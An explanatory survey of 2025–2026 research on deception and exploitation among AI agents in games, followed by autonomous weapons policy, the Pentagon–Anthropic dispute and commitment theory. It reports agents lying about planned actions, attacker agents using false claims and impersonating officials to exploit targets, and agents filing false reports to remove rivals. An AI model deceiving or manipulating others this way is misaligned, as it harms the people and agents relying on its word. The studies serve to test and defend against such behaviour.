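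In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a planning program. It needed extensive specialised training on games between people. A later analysis attributed its success mainly to good strategy and less to its communication skill.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play the board game Diplomacy without special training. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

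Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises (35.2 per cent) and Kimi K2 the most (51.2 per cent). The rate depended more on the type of promise than on the model.

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Stay out of a conflict | 10% to 30% |
| Do not attack | 19% to 49% |
| Join an attack | 60% to 78% |
| Support another player's units | 66% to 76% |

All four models kept most of their promises to leave other players alone but broke most of their promises to help them. Duffy and colleagues think the models were avoiding the promises that would most limit their freedom. But some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. Orders to support another unit were especially error-prone.

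The more honest models did not clearly do worse. In a separate set of 20 games per model, Duffy and colleagues scored each model on how long it survived, how much territory it held and how early it won. Gemini scored 39.5 and Kimi 40.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral Small scored 31.1 and broke about 46 per cent of its promises, an estimate based on its rates for each type of promise. It is also a much smaller model, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of dishonesty.

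Comparing games with and without messages comes closer to measuring how much a model loses by keeping a promise. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi by 3.1 points when nobody could negotiate, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 formed good relationships and then hesitated to take territory from its allies. However, removing the messages also removed any help o3 might have got from those allies, and the smaller gap could easily be chance.

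### Announcements in repeated games

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) distinguished what models planned, announced and did. The study put groups of five AI agents into six well-known games, each lasting ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, heard their announcements and then chose what to do. Agents were free to act differently from what they had announced.

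The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke, followed by their average payoff per round, when all five agents used the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (split a restaurant bill) | 96.7%; 2.00 | 26.7%; 2.00 | 98.4%; 2.99 |
| El Farol Bar (go out only if few others do) | 49.3%; -0.88 | 36.6%; 0.71 | 98.6%; 0.01 |
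| Tragedy of the Commons (fish a shared lake) | 74.2%; 1.12 | 53.8%; 1.15 | 10.1%; 2.05 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (someone must give up a reward) | 29.2%; -0.73 | 61.9%; -1.39 | 65.7%; -0.38 |
| Public Goods (pay into a shared pool) | 25.5%; 5.15 | 19.8%; 5.59 | 87.6%; 5.38 |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15.3%; 0.62 | 0%; 5.00 | 25.0%; 2.44 |

Claude broke none of its commitments in one game and 61.9 per cent in another, so a single figure for a model's honesty would mean little. When agents broke their word, their private plans often showed they had intended to from the start. This was true more than 90 per cent of the time in the games with the most broken announcements.

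In four of the six games, the model that broke the fewest announcements earned the most. In the other two, the Diner's Dilemma and the Volunteer's Dilemma, the model that broke the most announcements earned the most.

The games' payoffs explain much of this. In Weakest Link, each player earns three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice their own. All five Claudes announced an effort of 5, kept to it and earned 5, the maximum possible. An agent that secretly dropped to 4 would have earned only 4, so none of them could have gained by breaking its word.

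In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1, but everyone gets -5 if nobody volunteers. The first-round figures imply that about 60 per cent of the Claudes announced that they would volunteer but none did, so they all lost 5.

Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In Public Goods, both GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and few by the last. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 because its agents had begun to pay into the pool and tell the truth about it. GPT-5.2's agents had mostly learned to tell the truth about keeping their money, and their payoff slipped from 5.12 to 5.03, about what agents earn when they pay in nothing.

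### When one model sits among four of another

Each of these groups contained only one model, so no honest agent faced a dishonest rival running on a different model. Shi and colleagues also mixed the models, and the largest gaps appeared in the Diner's Dilemma. In this game, each diner gains 3.8 by switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one, because the others pay most of the extra cost. But everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one.

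A single Llama that announced first among four Claudes earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claudes earned 2.62. These averages would result if the Claudes always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Among four copies of GPT-5.2, Llama earned 0.82 and the GPT-5.2 copies earned 2.37.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as empty talk. This may be part of the explanation, but Llama was often deceptive itself. When it played among the Claudes, its deception rate was 55 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the Claudes. In all-Llama groups, it usually announced the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one. Llama seems to have lost money mainly because it kept ordering the cheap dish, whatever anyone had announced.

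When one Claude played with four Llamas and announced first, it earned 5.99 to their 1.95. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they earned 2 each because both always ordered the expensive dish. The models in this study differ in many ways, so even the results from mixed groups do not show how much a rule against lying would reduce a model's earnings.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) varied whether agents were given permission to lie. The agents built up industry and weapons, drew on a shared natural environment, and could announce whom they planned to attack. They deceived each other even when they had not been given permission. Permission made deception more frequent, but the increase came more from bluffs and diversions than from direct betrayal. Announcing attacks in advance still reduced the risk of extinction, although the agents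 kept fighting.

### Opponents that care only about profit

Several experiments in 2026 tested ways to make AI agents harder to exploit. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) first created better exploiters by repeatedly rewriting an attacking agent's instructions and keeping the versions that made the most money from a particular target. The attacker was always GPT-5.2, and it received no list of tricks to try.

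In one of the four games, two agents bargain over 100 points. Each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of profit to divide. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing. Before the search, the attacker made 20 to 22 points on average, or about half the profit. Afterwards it made between 39 and 65, depending on the target. Whenever it made more than 40, the target had accepted a loss it could have avoided by refusing the deal.

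The attackers mostly used false information and pressure. One told its target that profit was the total minus the target's own share, which would make a smaller share worth more. In an auction, another posed as an official and warned that the system would reject any bid above 3.

Wang and colleagues then showed each target the games in which it had done worst, asked it to write short rules for itself, and added those rules to its instructions. The table gives the targets' average profit against the same attackers.

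| Target | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | -25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | -24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | -17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | -15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | -13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi K2 | -2.40 | 5.70 |

This experiment changed only one side, and extra rules helped that side. A constraint can't raise the payoff a perfect player can guarantee, but it can stop an imperfect player from making a mistake. For example, a rule never to accept less than your costs removes only moves you should never make. The targets had lost money because they were exploitable, even though they were free to make any move.

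The rules solved only part of the problem. An even split would have given each target 20, and the best target made less than half of that. The attackers in this test had also not adapted to the rules. Wang and colleagues report early evidence that most protected agents still resisted attack when the attacker could search again, although a minority needed more rounds of rule-writing.

### Training models to be hard to exploit

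Training, unlike rules in the instructions, changes the model itself. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained two small open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, to imitate examples of good play. They then trained the models to earn points, with deductions for being exploitable, colluding with a partner or harming others.

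Arumugam and colleagues measured how much more a set of aggressive opponents earned than the model did. As in the robot race, testing against a fixed set of opponents may underestimate how exploitable the model is. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Game | Gemma: original, after imitation, after full training | Qwen: original, after imitation, after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.70, 0.83, 0.70 | 5.00, 3.13, 1.25 |
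| Auction | 0.15, 0.00, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Negotiation (a different version for each model) | 0.06, 6.03, 0.14 | 1.50, 2.00, 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 0.21, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.71, 0.35, 0.85 |

Qwen improved most in the prisoner's dilemma, which lasted eight rounds. With the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates in every round with someone who always defects has a gap of 5, and one who cooperates in only two of the eight rounds has a gap of 1.25. Qwen's average payoff against more cooperative opponents also rose, from 1.64 to 2.38.

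Gemma did not improve in that game, probably because it had little left to learn. Its starting gap was close to 0.63, the gap for a player who cooperates once and then retaliates.

Imitating examples sometimes made models easier to exploit. Gemma became far easier to exploit in the negotiation game because, according to Arumugam and colleagues, it had learned to give too much away. The full training fixed this and raised its payoff from 6.04 to 10.93. They describe imitation as consistently harmful to resistance, but in their figures it increased the gap in only four of the eight cases.

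A model that becomes harder to exploit can also win less. Partway through its poker training, Qwen reached a gap of zero but was losing 0.27 a hand against its ordinary training opponents, whereas the original model had won 0.03. It had apparently stopped making bets that worked only against weak players. With more training, it went back to winning slightly but became more exploitable than at the start.

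Comparing versions of the same model isolates the effect of the training better than a contest between different companies' models does. But the training changed the models' goals without removing any of their available moves. The comparison shows that a model can learn to defend itself while still being discouraged from collusion and harm, though not how well the same model would have done if trained only to win.

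### Agents that report each other

A third approach is to penalise the badly behaved agents and leave the well-behaved ones as they are. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using populations of half good and half bad agents. Because all the agents used the same underlying model and received the same rules of conduct, this is the clearest of these experiments on what happens when only one side keeps to a limit.

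They created the bad agents in two ways. They gave some extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which was unrelated to the tests but made the agents misbehave more widely. They told others to win at all costs, and gave some of these hints or direct orders to abuse the reporting system. For comparison, the good agents got extra training on good advice and secure code.

The agents competed for 15 rounds in one of three settings. They wrote social media posts to advertise products, ran rival chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. In the simplest reporting system, a single report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the game.

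The bad agents used this system against their competitors. In advertising and in the chatbot contest, agents with the bad training filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Good agents could not file false reports in return without breaking the rules.

The same agents reported more honestly in the fishing scenario. Removing a rival advertiser helps whether or not it has cheated, but someone who shares a lake gains most by removing those who overfish. Agents instructed to win at all costs made no such distinction, and their false reports removed most of the fishing population within three rounds.

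Having a small AI model check each report helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, and made no difference in the other. A false accuser still lost nothing, however, and could try again in the next round. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a reputation:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a reputation of two-thirds, just enough for its report alone to trigger a check. If an agent's reputation is lower, a check requires further reports against the same target.

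This version still lets an agent hide false reports among valid ones. With ten of each, its reputation is 12/23, or 0.52. Ye and Steinhardt's improved version makes each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent's reputation falls to 12/178, or about 0.07, and the system largely ignores that agent.

They scored each system on how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones, where a score of 1 is no better than chance. The table gives the scores for bad agents created through training.

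| System | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone who is reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove anyone whose report fails the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. These scores measure who gets removed, not how much an agent gives up by following the rules while it remains in the game. But a good agent that is wrongly removed loses everything it would have earned afterwards, and better enforcement reduces that loss.

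Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked best against agents directly ordered to abuse the system. It did worse than chance against the chatbots with bad training, because good agents also file mistaken reports and the checker makes errors. Growing penalties, which allow for an occasional honest mistake, are a better choice when it isn't known which kind of bad agent to expect.

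## Human approval of weapons that could fire alone

In some of Ye and Steinhardt's tests, an AI agent could remove a rival only after a second model had checked its report. Armed forces often give a person a similar role. The weapon finds a target but attacks only after that person approves.

According to UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Some weapons could already do this if their owners allowed it. Requiring human approval constrains these weapons, and an enemy can look for ways to exploit that constraint.

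### What approval costs in combat

Human approval takes time. Suppose a ship detects missiles 20 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, so they will arrive in about 67 seconds. If an officer needs 8 seconds to check and approve each shot, there is plenty of time to deal with a single missile. But if ten come together, the officer can approve only eight shots before the missiles arrive. Approving all ten at once would be quicker, but the officer would no longer be checking each target.

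Requiring human approval also takes more pilots. A pilot who has to watch a drone until it hits can fly only one at a time, so ten drones in the air need ten pilots.

Approval from a distance also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam with radio noise. A signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer on the target vehicle. If the pilot and the jammer transmit at the same power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds of the flight, when the pilot would be aiming or calling off the attack.

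A drone that may not strike without approval is useless when its radio link is jammed, and the enemy can jam it whenever it likes. Jamming can also disrupt the enemy's own radios, and it gives away the jammer's position, but an army that faces drones every day will usually accept both drawbacks.

### How both sides in Ukraine got around jamming

Early in the war in Ukraine, most attack drones could not steer themselves to a target, so they needed a radio link. Jamming was therefore a problem even for an army that did not require human approval for attacks. Both sides found two main ways around jamming.

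One response to radio jamming was to replace the drone's radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries video to the pilot and commands back. Russia began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break, but if it holds, the pilot stays in control until the drone hits.

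The other was autonomous terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works and software steers the drone for the last stretch. A jammer that protects only the area around the target cuts the link too late to stop the drone. A person has still approved the target, but can't call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside it.

It is hard to say how much the cable or terminal guidance helps, because companies that sell these systems have a reason to exaggerate their hit rates and armies have a reason to keep the real ones secret. Both methods keep the human decision. The cable protects the link needed for approval, and terminal guidance moves approval to earlier in the flight.

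### Attacks in which no person chose the target

Few fully autonomous attacks have been documented. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two. In one, in 2024, ten Ukrainian drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. He has an interest in making such weapons sound effective. Ars Technica called the attack a one-time test.

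In the second attack, in July 2026, a Russian drone resembling a model aeroplane killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Investigators found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with an ordinary commercial Nvidia chip.

People made important decisions in both cases, choosing the area near Bakhmut and the type of object in Zaporizhzhia, but they did not choose the individual targets. The Zaporizhzhia deaths are weak evidence that machines choose targets badly, because the drone seems to have hit a building on the way to the right one. A pilot with a working link might have steered around it.

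Weapons with less autonomy are far more common. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that armies have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not forbid a weapon to kill without a person approving each attack, though many people assume it does. The main policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgement by sending an autonomous weapon into a particular area for a particular hour, without seeing each target it attacks.

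The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

Some defensive weapons don't need the senior reviews, provided a person supervises them. These include weapons that protect ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, where waiting for approval is most dangerous. For example, the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

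The directive is stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. If such a weapon loses its communications link, it may attack only a target that an operator has already selected. The terminal guidance used in Ukraine would comply with this rule.

The defence secretary can change the directive without asking Congress. In July 2026 people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the department's definitions. By November the Pentagon had set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Neither Tan's proposal nor the working group is a new policy.

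### Must a state drop the requirement because its enemies have none?

The argument for dropping human approval has three premises:

1. The enemy uses weapons that attack without human approval, and nothing will stop it from doing so.
2. A force that waits for approval fights less effectively against such an enemy.
3. The gain from dropping approval outweighs the added harm from mistakes, friendly fire and escalation.

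The law of war applies to Russia's autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically requires a person to approve each attack, and Russia has resisted proposals for a binding agreement. The claim that the enemy has no such requirement is therefore broadly right, although there is little evidence so far that Russia has gained much from this freedom. In the two documented cases, Ukraine was the first to attack autonomously.

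The enemy's freedom to use autonomous weapons also matters less than the argument suggests. An army can jam its opponent's drones whether or not its own drones need approval. Autonomous weapons could let the enemy launch faster and larger attacks, because it no longer needs a pilot for each drone. This is a good reason to let defensive weapons fire automatically, which American policy already allows, but a weaker reason to let attacking drones choose their own targets.

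Whether requiring human approval makes a force less effective depends on the task. Waiting for approval can be fatal for a ship facing ten missiles, but it makes little difference to a planned strike on a bridge. For attack drones, the loss of effectiveness depends on how often jamming cuts the link and whether the force has a cheaper way around the jamming, such as a cable. Swarms are harder to fit with cables, so the strongest military case for autonomous attack is probably the shortage of pilots.

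These invented numbers show how mistakes affect the comparison. Suppose that when its link works, a drone that needs approval hits a proper target 60 per cent of the time and something else 2 per cent of the time. When the link fails, it cannot attack. A drone that chooses its own targets hits a proper one 40 per cent of the time and something else 10 per cent of the time, with or without a link. Each proper hit scores 1 point, and each wrong hit subtracts a penalty. The table gives the total score for 100 drones.

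| Penalty for a wrong hit | No approval needed | Approval needed, link fails 25% of the time | Link fails 50% | Link fails 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 43.5 | 29 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 40.5 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 5 | -10 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

Dropping approval is better only if jamming is heavy and wrong hits matter little. If a wrong hit counts as much as three proper ones, approval is still better even when the link fails three times in four. These results depend on the software being less accurate than the pilot. If it became just as accurate, approval would no longer prevent any mistakes but would still reduce the total whenever the link failed. An argument for human control that rests only on today's error rates could therefore fail if the software improves.

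A drone could also ask for approval while the link works and choose for itself when the link fails. With a penalty of 1 and a link that fails half the time, 100 such drones would score 44, which beats both alternatives. However, the enemy would then decide when nobody was checking the targets. It could jam the link near decoys, or near a village where a mistake would do its opponent the most political damage.

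Weapons sometimes hit a force's own troops or allies by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The Patriot's computers had misclassified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews relied on that classification. Human approval can therefore delay firing yet provide little protection, especially when the person approving has only seconds to decide and no other source of information.

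The risk of escalation is greatest before a war starts. One unauthorised shot is less dangerous between two armies already at full-scale war, like those in Ukraine, than between two navies watching each other in a disputed strait. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He was deciding what to report, not whether to fire, but a machine that acted on the warning would have done so without anyone questioning it.

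The argument for letting weapons fire without human approval is therefore strong for defence against massed attacks. It remains weak for attacks on people while the software makes more mistakes than a person would, and better software would still not remove the danger of an accidental war.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic argued in public about who should set such limits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the dispute began.

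American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

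On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

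Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and Anthropic sued six days later.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's case starts from the principle that an elected government, acting within the law, decides how its armed forces fight. On this view, a supplier that forbids certain uses of its product puts its own judgement above the law, although nobody elected it. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

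That uncertainty is worse with AI than with a rifle, because Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and the Pentagon cannot fully inspect how the training has changed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum by Pentagon official Emil Michael, who feared that the company might cause its software to stop working. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. If a model refused an order during a battle, soldiers could die before anyone could replace it.

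Anthropic's case rested largely on what its model could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He based this on the company's training and testing, from which it had learned of failures that a customer might not know about. The company also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered less protection than it seemed to.

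Anthropic also said it was not trying to run the military. It had stated its terms openly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic could not enforce the restrictions by technical means or see how the Pentagon used the model. No supplier could safely refuse a contract term if the government could blacklist it for doing so.

The limits themselves probably hindered the Pentagon little in the short run. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers. The limits applied to one product, not to the American armed forces, so an enemy could hardly exploit them. The Pentagon could still object that it might need the option later, or that other suppliers would copy the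 restrictions.

The two sides also didn't need to settle whether enemies were free of such limits. If Claude would choose targets badly, facing a ruthless enemy wouldn't improve its choices. Such an enemy does strengthen the Pentagon's demand for software it can count on, but that is a reason to choose a different supplier and doesn't by itself justify punishing the one that refused.

### Two courts and two answers

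The government had used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

Lin noted that the government no longer claimed Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

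On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 supply chain security law that defines risk more broadly. The majority held that a company can be a risk under that law even if its motives are good, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch off Claude remotely, but the judges said the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would shape their behaviour.

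Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The difference between the two laws explains only part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

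The label under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, but the one Lin set aside does not. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

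Neither court decided whether a weapon should be allowed to fire without human approval. If the Pentagon wins completely, suppliers will find it harder to require human approval by contract, and that requirement will be left to policies such as Directive 3000.09, to Congress or to a treaty.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty on autonomous weapons is still some way off. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states, held a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Its chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want.

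The United States favours voluntary guidelines and argues that existing law provides a framework for governing warfare. Before the conference, it had proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia also argued at the conference that existing law covers these weapons, and objected to the procedure. In an earlier paper, it had called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

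Supporters of binding rules reply that existing law was written with human decisions in mind. For example, Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law generally requires intent, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a commander whose drone, while out of contact, killed people in a way nobody foresaw.

It is hard to say how many states want a binding agreement. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour worldwide. At the conference, it counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it. In October, France and Germany joined a call for a strict negotiating mandate, but by the start of the conference a campaigner said they and Britain were proposing to leave open whether the result would be binding.

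That was close to the final compromise. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will the states decide whether to make it a binding protocol. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair, because the states have agreed to write the rules but could still make them optional.

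Even a binding agreement would be difficult to check. A drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference may be a single software setting. Its owner could show inspectors software that complies with the agreement in the morning and replace it that afternoon. Missile silos are easier to check because they are large, take months to build and show up in satellite photographs. Governments would also be reluctant to let rivals study a drone's software, since anyone who knows how it recognises tanks can work out how to disguise them.

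Wreckage can sometimes show whether a person could have approved a strike while the drone was in flight. The Zaporizhzhia drone gave investigators unusually clear evidence because it had no radio or cable through which to receive approval. But finding a radio would not prove that anyone had used it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that if jamming cuts the link, nobody can establish what the drone detected or selected as a target, even after the strike.

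## Limits that both sides accept and can inspect

Two states can both gain if both limit their weapons, but each needs a way to tell whether the other is cheating. The UN weapons talks face this problem with drone software, which is hard to check. The prisoner's dilemma shows how good the check has to be. With the same payoffs as before, each player gets 3 if both keep to the limit and 1 if both break it, while a player who breaks it alone gets 5.

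### How much cheating each side must catch

Suppose each side catches the other's cheating with probability d, in time to respond by dropping the limit too. A cheat gets 1 if the other side catches him and 5 if it doesn't, so he expects

5 × (1 - d) + 1 × d = 5 - 4d

He would get 3 by keeping to the limit, so cheating is worse only if d is greater than one half. Both sides can keep to the limit if each has a better than even chance of catching the other cheating.

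A larger gain from cheating raises this threshold. If undetected cheating is worth 9, the cheat expects 9 - 8d, and d must exceed three quarters. A slow response also raises it, because the cheat keeps his advantage until the other side responds. If cheating is worth 5 and the response comes a quarter of the way through the period, a cheat who is caught still averages 2, and d must exceed two thirds. If the response comes halfway through, he averages 3, the same as he would get honestly, so even certain detection gives him no reason to stop.

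| Value of undetected cheating | Immediate response | Response a quarter of the way through | Response halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 67% | Certain detection is not enough |
| 9 | 75% | Certain detection is not enough | Certain detection is not enough |

Detecting a violation achieves nothing if the other side does not act on it. NIPP (2026), an American policy institute critical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A government that acted on only 60 per cent of the violations it found would have to find more than 83 per cent of all violations to reach the threshold of acting on half of them.

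False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country one time in ten, and the agreement then collapses, honesty is worth 2.8 instead of 3. Inspectors must then catch a real cheat more than 55 per cent of the time.

### Giving up options in advance

The two sides might not need inspection if they could make cheating impossible. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies two players who can each rule out some of their own actions before the game starts. Each sees what the other has ruled out, and neither can reverse its choice.

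Limits that both sides accept and can inspect achieve rather little. Bade and colleagues proved that in any outcome such limits can support, at least one player is already making its best choice given the other's action, and would gain nothing from dropping its own limit. If the limits held both players back, either could have gained by loosening its own slightly, because the other's action would have stayed the same. Their proof covers choices along a scale, such as a tax rate, but the prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty. If one player rules out defection, the other does best to keep it available.

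Their example is two countries that compete for investment by cutting taxes on capital. Suppose a country that charges t per cent while its rival charges r per cent gets a payoff of t × (30 - 2t + r). Without a treaty, both charge 10 per cent and get 200 each. They would get 225 each if both charged 15 per cent, but either could then raise its payoff to about 253 by cutting its rate to 11.25 per cent. The best they can do with limits of this kind is for one country to bind itself to about 10.7 per cent. The other then chooses about 10.2 per cent, and the first gets about 201 and the second about 207.

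Both countries gain, but only a small part of what a binding agreement could give them. Letting the players give up options in several small steps does not help, because it leads to the same set of outcomes. The published version, *Bilateral commitment* (2009), confirms that in some games these limits can still make both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game.

Both sides do much better if each can make its limit depend on the other's. Under many treaties, for example, neither side is bound until both have ratified. But conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this problem by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action.

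In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or goes without a lawyer, gets at most 1. Kalai and colleagues proved that in any two-player game, suitable conditional commitments can support every possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what she could get if the other tried to minimise her payoff.

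Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had earlier given the idea a literal form. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can submit this one:

If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

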